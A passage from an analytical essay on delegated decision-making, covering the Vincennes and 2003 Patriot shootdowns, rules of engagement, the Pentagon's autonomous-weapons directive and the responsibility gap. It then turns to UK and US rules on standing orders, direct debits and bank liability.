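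Some disputed that the rules had been adequate, and the Pentagon later gave ships broader authority to defend themselves. Because it had already punished a captain for failing to use his discretion, later captains almost certainly understood that they were expected to use theirs.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both airliners and Iranian military aircraft. It was Iran Air Flight 655, on its way to Dubai. Sailors on the *Vincennes* misidentified it as an F-14 fighter, and some reported that it was descending towards the ship. The crew radioed repeated warnings and got no reply. Captain Will Rogers told his headquarters that he intended to fire once the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles. Headquarters agreed, but told him to warn the aircraft first. He waited until it was about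 10 miles away and then fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board about seven minutes after takeoff.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation compared the crew's reports with the ship's recordings, which showed that the airliner had been climbing the whole time and transmitting a civilian code. The *Vincennes*'s equipment had the right altitude, but the crew misreported it. In 2003, by contrast, Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft that a machine had wrongly classified. Fogarty thought stress and expectation had probably played a large part in the crew's errors, with some sailors reading the data to fit their belief that a fighter was coming. He found that Rogers had acted prudently given the information and the few minutes he had, and recommended no punishment. Rogers kept his command and later received a medal for his time as captain.

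Both captains had permission to fire, and both had only minutes to judge whether an aircraft was hostile. Sharp's investigation looked at what Brindel had done over the preceding weeks to prepare his crew, while Fogarty's concentrated on what Rogers believed when he fired. If Fogarty had looked harder at how Rogers had prepared his crew, he might have expected more of a captain whose team could not reliably tell him whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had followed the same aircraft and decided that it was not a threat.

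The *Vincennes* also shows that an escalation rule can achieve little when the superior depends on the executor for the facts. Rogers asked his superiors, but they had no better picture of the aircraft than the one his ship had given them, so their agreement gave the decision more authority without making it better informed.

The 2005 rules have a related gap, because under them commanders judge a threat on the facts known to "US forces", not on the facts known to the person who fires. The airliner's true altitude was in the *Vincennes*'s computer and available on its screens. It is hard to say whether US forces "knew" it, and the released text does not settle the question. In blaming Rogers, it seems right to count only what reached him. But then every person in the chain can act reasonably on what the last one said, and 290 people can die without anyone having done wrong. Nobody on the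 ship lost a career over the shootdown, but in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting legal liability.

### Are the rules too broad?

Corn argues that the self-defense rules were written for ships like these and are now applied too broadly. The first version, in 1981, covered only naval forces and was meant to protect aircraft carriers from a surprise Soviet attack without letting a nervous captain start a world war. An attack on a warship is close to an attack on the country, so the language of national self-defense was a reasonable fit. Later versions applied the same tests to platoons and individual soldiers. But a platoon fighting off bandits while guarding food after an earthquake is not defending the United States from attack. Because soldiers use force as agents of the state, Corn would hold small units to the law that governs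 such agents.

His most telling example is the second battle of Fallujah, in Iraq, in 2004. Under the Marines' orders, no force had been declared hostile, so they could fire only in self-defense. But the same orders treated anyone openly carrying weapons in the area as showing hostile intent, unless there was evidence to the contrary, and allowed Marines to attack them. In effect, Marines could shoot a class of people on sight. Permission to shoot people because of their status normally requires a declaration by a senior authority, but the orders presented each shot as a Marine's response to a threat. If a shooting later looked wrong, the Marine would seem to have made a judgment that his superiors had largely made for him.

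A Marine lawyer, whom Corn cites without naming, said that units in Afghanistan often stretched self-defense to avoid asking headquarters for permission to attack. NATO's rules there allowed attacks on people who showed hostile intent but posed no imminent threat, though commanders were supposed to seek approval for some of those attacks. A unit could skip the request by calling the threat imminent. Some units went further and deliberately drew insurgents into attacking so that they could fire back. When soldiers who had learned these habits in Afghanistan went to Haiti to help after the 2010 earthquake, they brought what an Army lawyer described as an overly aggressive attitude to self-defense.

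Much of this evidence comes from interviews and other military lawyers' accounts, so it is better evidence that the practice existed than of how common it was. Corn also believes that most of the attacks would have been lawful under the ordinary law of armed conflict. He objects that troops justified them on the wrong grounds, and that the same grounds will be available where there is no war.

The first argument for broad rules is that hesitation can be deadly. In October 1983 a truck bomb destroyed the US Marines' compound at Beirut airport and killed 241 American servicemen. An official commission found that the rules of engagement, which the Marines carried on two different cards, had contributed to a mindset that left them less ready for the attack. A narrow definition of imminence might also force a ship to wait until a missile was in the air, when it could be too late to stop it. Trumbull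 disagrees with parts of the legal theory behind the American rules but still treats a unit's right to defend itself as fundamental, and stresses that commanders often have to decide on incomplete and conflicting information.

These reasons support giving wide discretion to someone who has no time to ask. They are much weaker for a unit that has a working radio and has spent ten minutes watching men dig a hole in a road. The 2005 definition covers both cases, since a threat can be imminent without being immediate. A better rule would keep the broad test for emergencies and require a call whenever the unit could safely wait for an answer. This rule would not have saved Flight 655, but it would make it harder for a unit to use self-defense to bypass its headquarters.

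Such a rule would still depend on what troops think their superiors really want. In March 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised "No stupid rules of engagement" for the operation against Iran. By June, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, had sent his subordinate commanders a memo on their duty to protect civilians. His spokesman told Breaking Defense that the memo was a general reminder (*In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians*, 2026). A young officer could have heard two quite different instructions about when to fire, even if the standing rules had not changed.

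## Weapons that fire by rules set in advance: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The computer on the *Vincennes* recorded the airliner's altitude correctly, but the crew misreported it. Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, American soldiers operating the Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles, trusted a computer that was wrong. The Patriot's computer labels each object on the radar by comparing it with criteria that people far from the battlefield programmed beforehand. A sailor applying rules of engagement has to work out what is flying towards the ship, whereas a Patriot crew gets that identification from the computer.

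Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Three aircrew died.

### How a Tornado came to look like a missile

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at 2:48 a.m. local time, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what an RAF board of inquiry found.

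The battery was there to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriots had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. But their rules of engagement let them fire in self-defense at an *anti-radiation missile*, which homes in on radar signals such as the Patriot's own.

The computer recognised these missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to *IFF* ("identification friend or foe"), a system in which equipment on friendly aircraft automatically answers a signal from a ground station. The criteria were "very broad" because they were based on the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known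 threat from Iraq.

Broad criteria make sense for a battery that the Army might send anywhere, because a missile that the computer fails to recognise could kill the crew. Once the battery had a destination, somebody needed to narrow the criteria. They were the trigger, in the terms used for the tenant's rent, and they were far too broad for the place where the authority applied.

The Tornado gave no IFF reply because its equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power. Ground crew had tested the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. But some power failures did not show up in the cockpit, and the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF signal during the mission. The RAF had a procedure for returning without IFF, but the crew did not know they needed it. The computer's criteria counted the lack of a reply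 as a sign of an enemy, although a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would also fail to reply.

All coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 as well as the encrypted Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely, although a Tornado with no power to its IFF might not have answered in either mode.

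### One minute to decide

The soldiers' screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) signal and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's flight path changed. Waiting was the best check they had, but their training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The training covered missiles in general and did not focus on the threat from Iraq or on false alarms. It is also hard to blame anyone for not waiting when the screen shows a missile a minute away.

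The crew could not easily ask anyone else because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had proper voice and data links. The Ministry of Defence describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning apart from its headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft without working IFF.

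Captain Rogers of the *Vincennes* could reach his headquarters, but it knew only what he told it. The Patriot crew, by contrast, had no quick way to find out whether their headquarters knew something useful. Yet they had the same permission to fire in self-defense as they would have had with a working data link. A commander could have limited that permission, for example by requiring a battery without a link to get confirmation from a second sensor before firing on a supposed anti-radiation missile. A real missile might have hit the battery while the crew looked for confirmation, and someone with more than a minute to think should have weighed that risk.

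### The second aircraft

Less has been published about the F/A-18 shootdown. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its public summary gives little more than the system's classification of one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The second was the F/A-18, and Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names its pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White of Abilene, Texas.

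Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, gives a fuller account in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, the soldiers kept their launchers on standby. When what looked like a ballistic missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, and the system, which was in automatic mode, fired. Nobody had ordered it to fire. In the Tornado's case, soldiers had made the final decision, though with little information. White's death resulted from two earlier decisions, to leave the system in automatic mode and to make the launchers ready, by people who did not yet intend to fire.

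In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the Patriot's radar in response, according to Fox News.

The Patriots also did what the Army had sent them to do. They engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and it called the Patriot's missile defense a substantial success overall.

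The system's accuracy depends on what one counts. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of the war, and Patriots shot down two of them, or roughly 1 in 20,000. But Patriots hit only eleven targets, the nine missiles and those two aircraft, so nearly one in five was friendly. The first figure would have pleased an engineer testing how often the computer mislabelled a passing aircraft, but a soldier looking at an alarm needs the second, which is bad because real missiles were so rare. The Board also pointed out that with about 60 batteries watching all those flights, there were millions of chances for a mistake, so even a very unlikely failure could kill someone.

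The Board also found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and designed for heavy missile attacks, in which no crew could keep up. In Iraq, however, friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

### Whom the inquiries faulted

Neither public summary blames an individual. The Ministry of Defence states that the crew complied with their rules of engagement, and the RAF board listed eight contributory factors. The right-hand column below is an inference from the board's findings.

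| Factor | What the board found | When someone could have put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | Too broad for the threat from Iraq | When preparing the battery for Iraq |
| Rules of engagement | Not robust enough to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft | When commanders issued them |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | Before the crew deployed |
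| Operating apart from headquarters | Communications equipment still in transit | When commanders put the battery on duty without it |
| Battery's IFF procedures | Mode 1 codes not loaded | Before the Tornado took off |
| Tornado's IFF | A fault unknown to the aircrew | When designing the cockpit warning, or with a check after take-off |
| Routes and airspace control | Planners had not allowed for the Patriots' positions and likely arcs of fire | When planning the return route |
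| Orders and instructions | Misleading guidance on flying without IFF | When writing the guidance |

The Patriot crew followed their rules and killed two allies, whereas the officer on the *Fitzgerald* broke a rule that would probably have saved the ship. Almost all the failures behind the shootdown came before the minute in which the crew had to act, and many were the work of people who never saw the Tornado on a screen. As the minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament, no single cause was to blame.

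The Defense Science Board was harsher, though its criticism was of institutions. It said the encrypted IFF mode had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve and money to fix it. It also faulted the assumption that air defense systems routinely share what they detect, when a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

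The RAF commander who reviewed the British inquiry's findings wanted every aircraft to test its IFF with a control authority after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board's inquiry called for safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more oversight and control by the soldiers operating the Patriot. SpaceNews took the board's main message to be that the Patriots had too much autonomy.

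More human control would not have been enough. On the *Vincennes*, people controlled the decision to fire and still got it wrong. A soldier who can veto the computer's choice but knows only what the computer shows will usually agree with it. Both crews needed information from another source, such as a second radar or a list of aircraft due home at that hour. The Board also recommended better shared information, which seems more important than its call for more human control.

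### What the Pentagon requires of such weapons

The Pentagon now has a policy on weapons of this kind, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reported that the department revised the directive in January 2023 but left its core unchanged.

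Under the directive, a weapon system is *autonomous* if it can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. If an operator can watch and override it, it is *operator-supervised*. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. These categories depend on how people use a weapon as well as on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but whose operators use it only with a person making the final decision. A Patriot likewise moves towards another category when its crew switches it to automatic.

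The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". No official definition of "appropriate" exists. In 2016 the US Mission to the United Nations called the phrase deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and where it operates. A commander can exercise that judgment in advance, when deciding where to send the weapon and what it may attack. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot, so it allows unattended acts in principle.

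The weapon must also pass realistic tests showing that it works as intended. It must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or break off or ask an operator before continuing. This requirement limits the weapon's scope and builds an escalation rule into the machine. The summary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* emphasizes that people must also be able to intervene if the weapon starts to behave in unintended ways.

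Finally, senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces use them. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* contains a provision, passed by Congress, on notifying Congress of such waivers. Some operator-supervised defensive weapons are exempt from senior review. Breaking Defense reported that one exemption covers systems that protect unmanned vehicles, provided they target equipment and not people. Another covers the defense of occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks, and could well apply to a new system much like the Patriot.

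An exemption from full review that depends on a weapon's intended target gives little protection when the weapon misidentifies what it is firing at. Armies need missile defenses quickly, and an incoming missile has no crew to kill by mistake, but the Tornado's crew died because a computer classified their aircraft as a missile. Even a full review might have missed that error, because reviewers study a design, and several of the eight factors behind the shootdown arose when people set up one particular battery in Kuwait.

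Just Security describes a case in which a commander's judgment may no longer hold by the time the weapons arrive. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance flight saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones get there. The commander approved an attack on the formation, and it is uncertain whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. An officer leading the attack could radio back and ask, but a drone out of contact can only follow instructions it already has, so the commander has to settle the question before launch.

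### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Secretary of Defense (the "Secretary of War" in the order) to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision schedule. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) asks for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It also tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

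The deadline was 3 September, but in early December the 2023 text was still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have issued a revision without announcing it, although it has to notify Congress of changes within 30 days.

The memorandum requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent its use. This guards against the danger of a supplier switching off a missile battery during an attack. But it also means that the company that built the system, which might be the first to learn of a fault, could warn the military but couldn't shut the system down.

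Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Defense Secretary a week after the memorandum, worried that a rushed update might shorten testing or limit human judgment. He first asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including cases where an AI system recommends the target to a person. The Tornado's loss resembled those cases, since soldiers launched the missile mainly because of how the computer had labeled the aircraft.

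Congress has been drafting its own rules. A Senate committee's version of the annual defense bill would require human supervision, a way to terminate an attack, enough data for the people in control to monitor the system, and records of how it selected its targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, which might have made the Patriot's poor IFF record harder to ignore, and forbid AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The office that would have to check the tests faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon but would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In the summer,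 the Arms Control Association considered it uncertain whether the Senate rules would win final passage.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that an autonomous weapon can kill people without anyone being responsible. Andreas Matthias described this *responsibility gap* in a 2004 article about machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Their reasoning can be set out like this:

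1. A person is responsible for a death only if he or she could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. Nobody can foresee or control what a sufficiently autonomous weapon will do, because its makers cannot predict its choices and its commander does not make them.
3. So no person is responsible when such a weapon kills someone wrongly.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because it makes no sense to blame or punish it.
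5. So nobody is responsible.

Sparrow adds that fighting a war justly requires someone to answer for each death, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for a commander to fully control but not mature enough to be blamed for what they do.

The claim about the machine is the hardest to dispute, at least for current weapons, because switching off a Patriot or rewriting its software would not punish anyone.

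The opening premise is reasonable as an account of blame, but it does not hold for other kinds of responsibility. An employer pays for harm it could not have prevented, and a navy captain answers for a collision while he is asleep. Even if the rest of the argument succeeded, a government could still owe the dead crew's families compensation and an explanation. Sparrow could fairly reply that a payment is not enough when a weapon has killed someone, and that the families are owed a person who answers for the decision.

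The second premise is the weakest. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we blame him because he chose to drink and drive. Responsibility for a weapon's mistake can be *traced* in the same way to the decision to use it. Although nobody could have foreseen that a Patriot would hit this Tornado on this night, many people could have foreseen that some friendly aircraft would fail to answer an IFF signal, because it had happened repeatedly in exercises. The Patriot also applied fixed criteria that anyone with access could have read. Matthias was concerned with machines whose behaviour changes as they learn, which is harder to foresee. But a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do at least knows that it is unpredictable, and can keep it away from places where a mistake would kill people.

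Blame can't always be traced to an earlier decision. Suppose the Army had narrowed the criteria, repaired the IFF and connected every battery to its headquarters, and a Patriot had still shot down a friendly aircraft because of a fault no test could have found. The decision to use it would have been reasonable, and there would be no mistake to trace the blame to. This looks more like an ordinary accident, such as the failure of a well-maintained engine, than the responsibility gap Sparrow would call it, and people already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. Armies should have to meet a high standard before they claim this excuse, because the people killed usually had no say in the risk.

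Another reply is that people can be responsible for actions they do not directly control. Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that armies already divide responsibility along the chain of command. A general does not choose each soldier's targets but shares responsibility for what the soldiers do, because he sets the limits they work within. The officers and civilians who set a weapon's limits can share responsibility for what it does in the same way.

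This works well for military discipline, since an army could hold the commander of an autonomous weapon to the same strict standard as a navy captain, but it works less well for criminal law. Command responsibility under the Rome Statute starts with a crime by the commander's forces, and a machine cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors would need to show that the commander's own decision to use the weapon was criminal, for instance because he knew it could not tell soldiers from civilians. In the case of the scattered tanks, according to Just Security, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the attack could be held responsible for unlawful strikes on them.

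The Patriot shootdowns point to a more ordinary problem than the one Matthias and Sparrow had in mind. Nearly every fault that contributed to the Tornado's loss was foreseeable, but the faults belonged to different people: programmers, trainers, planners, commanders and an aircraft's designers. Each can fairly say that his own part alone would not have killed anyone. Armies can reduce this problem by naming one officer who must confirm, before a weapon goes into use, that its criteria suit the place and that its communications links work. That officer would not deserve all the blame for a shootdown, but he would have to explain it, and he would have a strong reason to ask about missing communications equipment.

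### The nearest human

When responsibility is this scattered, it can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a *moral crumple zone*, in a 2019 article of the same name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, the human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame and protect the technology and the organisation behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, much of the blame fell on operators struggling with confusing information from their machines.

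The Patriot crew would have made an ideal moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a wider system's failure, because they were the last people to act and could have waited. The Ministry of Defence deserves credit for stating that the crew had followed their rules and for looking at who wrote those rules, but its summary does not name anyone else. It was right to protect the crew from unfair blame, but the families were still left with no one who answered for the earlier decisions.

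Blaming the nearest human is sometimes fair. A fair test is whether the person had enough time, good enough information and the authority to act differently. Coppock, on the *Fitzgerald*, had about ten minutes, a correct rule and a telephone to the captain. The Patriot crew had the authority, but only a minute to decide and a screen that showed wrong information. If an army responds to such an accident by adding an approval button, without giving the operator more time or another source of information, the change mainly provides someone to blame for the next accident. The Senate committee's draft is better in this respect because it would require both human responsibility and the data a person needs to exercise it.

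### Advance control directives

If there is no time for judgment during an attack, people could make more of the judgments beforehand. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders write *advance control directives* for autonomous weapons, modeled on the advance care directives in which patients state what treatment they would want if they lost the capacity to decide.

Devitt is concerned with weapons whose pace does not suit human attention. Some, such as defenses against a cyberattack, act too quickly for anyone to follow. Others, such as an unmanned submarine on a long patrol, act so slowly that a person watching would lose concentration. Swarms are also hard to follow because many machines decide things at once. In each case, a nominal supervisor may understand very little of what is going on.

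Her answer begins with *advance control planning*. Commanders work with a system while engineers are still developing it, and then in exercises and trials, until they know how it behaves. Simulations slow a fast weapon down so that commanders can go through each decision, and speed a slow one up so that they can follow months of patrol. For a swarm, simulations can run through many different risks at high speed, and people then study the range of results. A group with the authority to decide, advised by experts and under no time pressure, then selects what the system may do in stated future circumstances. Its members must be confident that the system can identify legitimate targets, and they accept accountability for its use. The directive records their decisions and who is accountable.

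Such a process might well have saved the Tornado. A group that simulated the air war over Iraq, with thousands of friendly flights and a few enemy missiles, would have had a good chance of noticing that the criteria were too broad. Someone would probably have asked what happens when a friendly aircraft's IFF fails, since it had failed so often in training. The group would have found it harder to notice the missing communications equipment, because that problem was specific to one battery in one week. To catch problems like that, a directive would need conditions to check on the day and a person who could suspend it if they were not met.

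The comparison with patients is useful but has limits. A patient decides about her own body, whereas a commander decides about other people's lives, and the Tornado's crew had no part in deciding what a Patriot could treat as a missile. The main reason to follow a patient's directive, even an unwise one, is respect for her wishes. That reason doesn't apply to a commander's directive, which needs to be justified by how well it protects people.

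A patient's directive also takes effect because she can no longer decide. Commanders usually still can, though they may be asleep, busy or out of contact, so they have reason to keep checking whether their directives still fit and to quickly withdraw any that don't. And when a patient's directive doesn't cover a situation, a doctor or relative at the bedside can ask what she would have wanted. Such documents are workable in large part because of this, since nobody foresees every illness. By contrast, a Patriot computer could only apply its criteria to a descending Tornado.

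Finally, an enemy, unlike an illness, might search the directive for loopholes. If commanders set a weapon not to fire on anything that gives a certain signal, the enemy has a reason to copy that signal. Commanders would therefore have to keep parts of the directive secret and revise it often, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether they decided responsibly.

Devitt proposes a method and does not specify what any particular directive should permit. The method would be most useful as a source of evidence after a shootdown, because investigators could see which risks the commanders had considered, which they had accepted, and who had signed. But a signature proves little if the simulations left out the failure that mattered or the commanders approved hundreds of pages they had not understood. For the Patriot in Kuwait, a single page might have been enough if it had stated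 what Iraq could fire, what to do about an aircraft that did not reply, and who had to approve putting the battery on duty without a link to its headquarters.

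## Bank standing orders and direct debits

A customer can predict what a bank will do with a standing order because the whole instruction takes only a few seconds to read. With a direct debit, the customer lets a company, such as a phone provider or a gym, decide how much to take from their account and when. Lawmakers and banks have had to settle who pays when one of these arrangements goes wrong.

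Most of the UK's rules are in *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) proposes to reform them and asks, among other things, whether the rules on consent and unauthorised payments need updating for AI agents.

### Who fixes the amount and the date

With a standing order, the payer fixes the amount and the payment dates. If a tenant's rent rises from £900 to £950, her landlord can't change the order, so she has to do it herself.

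With a *direct debit*, the payee fixes them. The customer gives a business permission to collect money from her account, and the business passes that permission to her bank. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Direct debits and continuous payment authorities*, the business can then change what it collects as long as it tells her first. (The Service settles disputes between customers and financial firms.)

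With a *continuous payment authority*, the payee charges the customer's debit or credit card. Gyms, subscription services and short-term lenders often use this arrangement. According to *Recurring card payments* (2025), a guide from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, a business may charge the card at any time and in varying amounts if the customer agreed to that. The payments may continue after she gets a new card. She may have typed her card number into a website years ago and have no list of the businesses that still hold it.

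The bank has almost no discretion under any of these arrangements. With a direct debit or a card authority, however, the business acts as a second executor. It decides how much to take and also receives the money, which is a good reason to protect the payer more as control moves to the payee. Direct debits do give the payer more protection than standing orders, but card authorities give less than direct debits.

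| | Standing order | Direct debit | Continuous payment authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the amount and date | The payer | The payee, with notice of changes | The payee, within what the payer agreed |
| Notice of a change | Not needed, because the payer makes it | Normally 10 working days | Depends on the agreement |
| Last chance to stop a payment | End of the business day before | End of the business day before | End of the business day before |
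| If the payee takes too much | Cannot happen | Full and immediate refund of an error; also a legal right to a refund if the amount was unexpectedly high | Legal right to a refund if the amount was unexpectedly high |

### Giving permission and withdrawing it

In UK law, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series that includes it, so a tenant can consent once to years of rent payments. She can also consent through the payee, as she does with a direct debit. If she and her bank have agreed to allow it, she can consent after the payment, which is a form of ratification.

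The payer can withdraw her consent to a series of payments at any time, and later payments are then unauthorised. But under the Payment Services Regulations, she must stop an individual payment by the end of the business day before it is due. To stop rent due on Thursday 1 October 2026, she must tell the bank by the end of Wednesday 30 September. After that, she needs the bank's agreement and, for a direct debit, the payee's.

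The main American rules are in section 1005.10 of Regulation E (eCFR, *Preauthorized transfers*). A consumer must authorise recurring electronic payments from her account in writing, with a signature or similar authentication, and whoever obtains the authorisation must give her a copy. Lenders generally may not make a loan conditional on repayment by this method, which helps keep the permission voluntary.

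An American consumer has to act sooner than a British one to stop a payment. She must tell her bank, orally or in writing, at least three business days beforehand, which for the same 1 October payment means by Monday 28 September. The bank may also ask her to confirm an oral instruction in writing within 14 days. If it asks and she doesn't, the instruction lapses and the bank may honour later debits, according to the official commentary from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. November's rent could then go out even though she had stopped October's.

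Cancelling has not always worked. When the FCA checked about 40,000 requests to cancel card authorities in early 2013, only around 70% had stopped the payments, although most firms gave refunds when the request failed. In one case study in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Continuous payment authorities*, a customer asked her bank to cancel an authority, but the bank cancelled only her card.

A cancelled direct debit can also be reinstated. In a dispute described in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5247580*, a local authority's direct debit was cancelled on 11 July 2024, reinstated the next day, and cancelled again that day through online banking. NatWest said the local authority could set up, cancel and reinstate direct debits without the bank having any control over this. The customer said the local authority had told her that NatWest requested the reinstatement. No money left the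 account, but she had no easy way to find out which of them was right. Her right to withdraw permission protects her much less if someone else can restore that permission without asking her.

### When the bank makes a mistake

A bank that receives a payment order must normally get the money to the payee's bank by the end of the next business day. If a standing order goes wrong, the Payment Services Regulations make the payer's bank liable unless it can prove that the payee's bank received the right amount on time. If it can't prove this, it must refund the payer without undue delay and restore her account to the state it would have been in without the error. If she asks, it must also try to trace the payment immediately and without charge, whether or not it is liable.

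With a direct debit, the payee's bank is responsible for passing on the payment request correctly. If that bank proves it did so and the payment still went wrong, the Payment Services Regulations generally require the payer's bank to refund the payer immediately.

If a bank makes a payment that the customer never authorised, or had cancelled in time, the Payment Services Regulations normally require it to refund the money by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment. The customer must report the problem without undue delay, and normally within 13 months of the debit.

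The customer does not have to prove that anyone at the bank was careless. The bank agreed to carry out a precise instruction, so she only has to show that the payment did not match it.

### When the payee takes too much

Suppose a phone company that usually collects £30 a month takes £300. The customer authorised the company to collect what she owed, so the payment may well count as authorised. The Payment Services Regulations still entitle her to a refund of the full £300 from her bank if two conditions hold:

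1. Her authorisation did not specify the exact amount.
2. The amount was more than she could reasonably have expected, given her past spending, her contract with the bank and the circumstances.

The payer must ask for a refund within eight weeks of the debit. Under the Payment Services Regulations, the bank then has 10 business days to refund her or explain its refusal, though the period restarts if it needs more information from her. Her contract with the bank can remove the right to a refund if she gave her consent directly to the bank and, where applicable, was given details of the payment at least four weeks ahead. Direct debits in euros carry an unconditional right to a refund.

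Under the UK's Direct Debit Guarantee, a customer is entitled to a full and immediate refund from her bank if either the bank or the business collecting the payment makes an error. She doesn't have to work out which of them was at fault or pursue the business herself. The Guarantee sets no time limit, but according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Direct debits*, a bank may fairly ask for evidence before refunding payments made long ago.

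A customer who gets a refund still owes the phone company for her calls. If she was not entitled to the refund, she must return it when the company asks.

The Guarantee does not cover card authorities, even though they can give the payee the most freedom. A cardholder has a legal right to a refund of an unexpectedly large payment, and her card issuer must refund payments she did not agree to or had already cancelled. But a billing error does not automatically entitle her to a refund from the issuer. Banks vet every organisation before it can collect direct debits, so they can turn away a business that seems likely to cost them refunds. That may explain the gap, but a customer whose gym charges her card is still less protected than one who pays by direct debit.

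American law relies more on warning people. If a payment will differ from the last one or from the agreed amount, the payee or the bank must send the consumer written notice of the amount and date at least 10 days before the payment. They can also let the consumer choose to hear only about payments outside a certain range. A household whose electricity bill is normally between $80 and $120 might choose to hear only about bills outside that range. This escalation rule lets the issuer choose how often to be interrupted, and it works better for electricity bills than Benson's 3-mile rule did in a shipping lane.

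All these notices are required only when the payment changes. If the amount stays the same but the reason for paying has gone, nobody has to tell the customer anything.

### Philipp v Barclays

The UK Supreme Court has considered how far a bank has a duty to step in when a payment plainly makes no sense. Lord Leggatt's judgment in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), with which the other four judges agreed, is now the leading statement of the rule.

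In 2018 a fraudster claiming to work for the Financial Conduct Authority persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to move their savings into "safe accounts". She went to a Barclays branch twice in March and instructed the bank to send £400,000, then £300,000, to companies in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays phoned her before each transfer, and she confirmed both. A police officer had already warned the couple that someone was defrauding them, but they would not cooperate. They lost most of their life savings. Mrs Philipp sued Barclays, arguing that it should not have paid if it had reasonable grounds to believe she was being defrauded.

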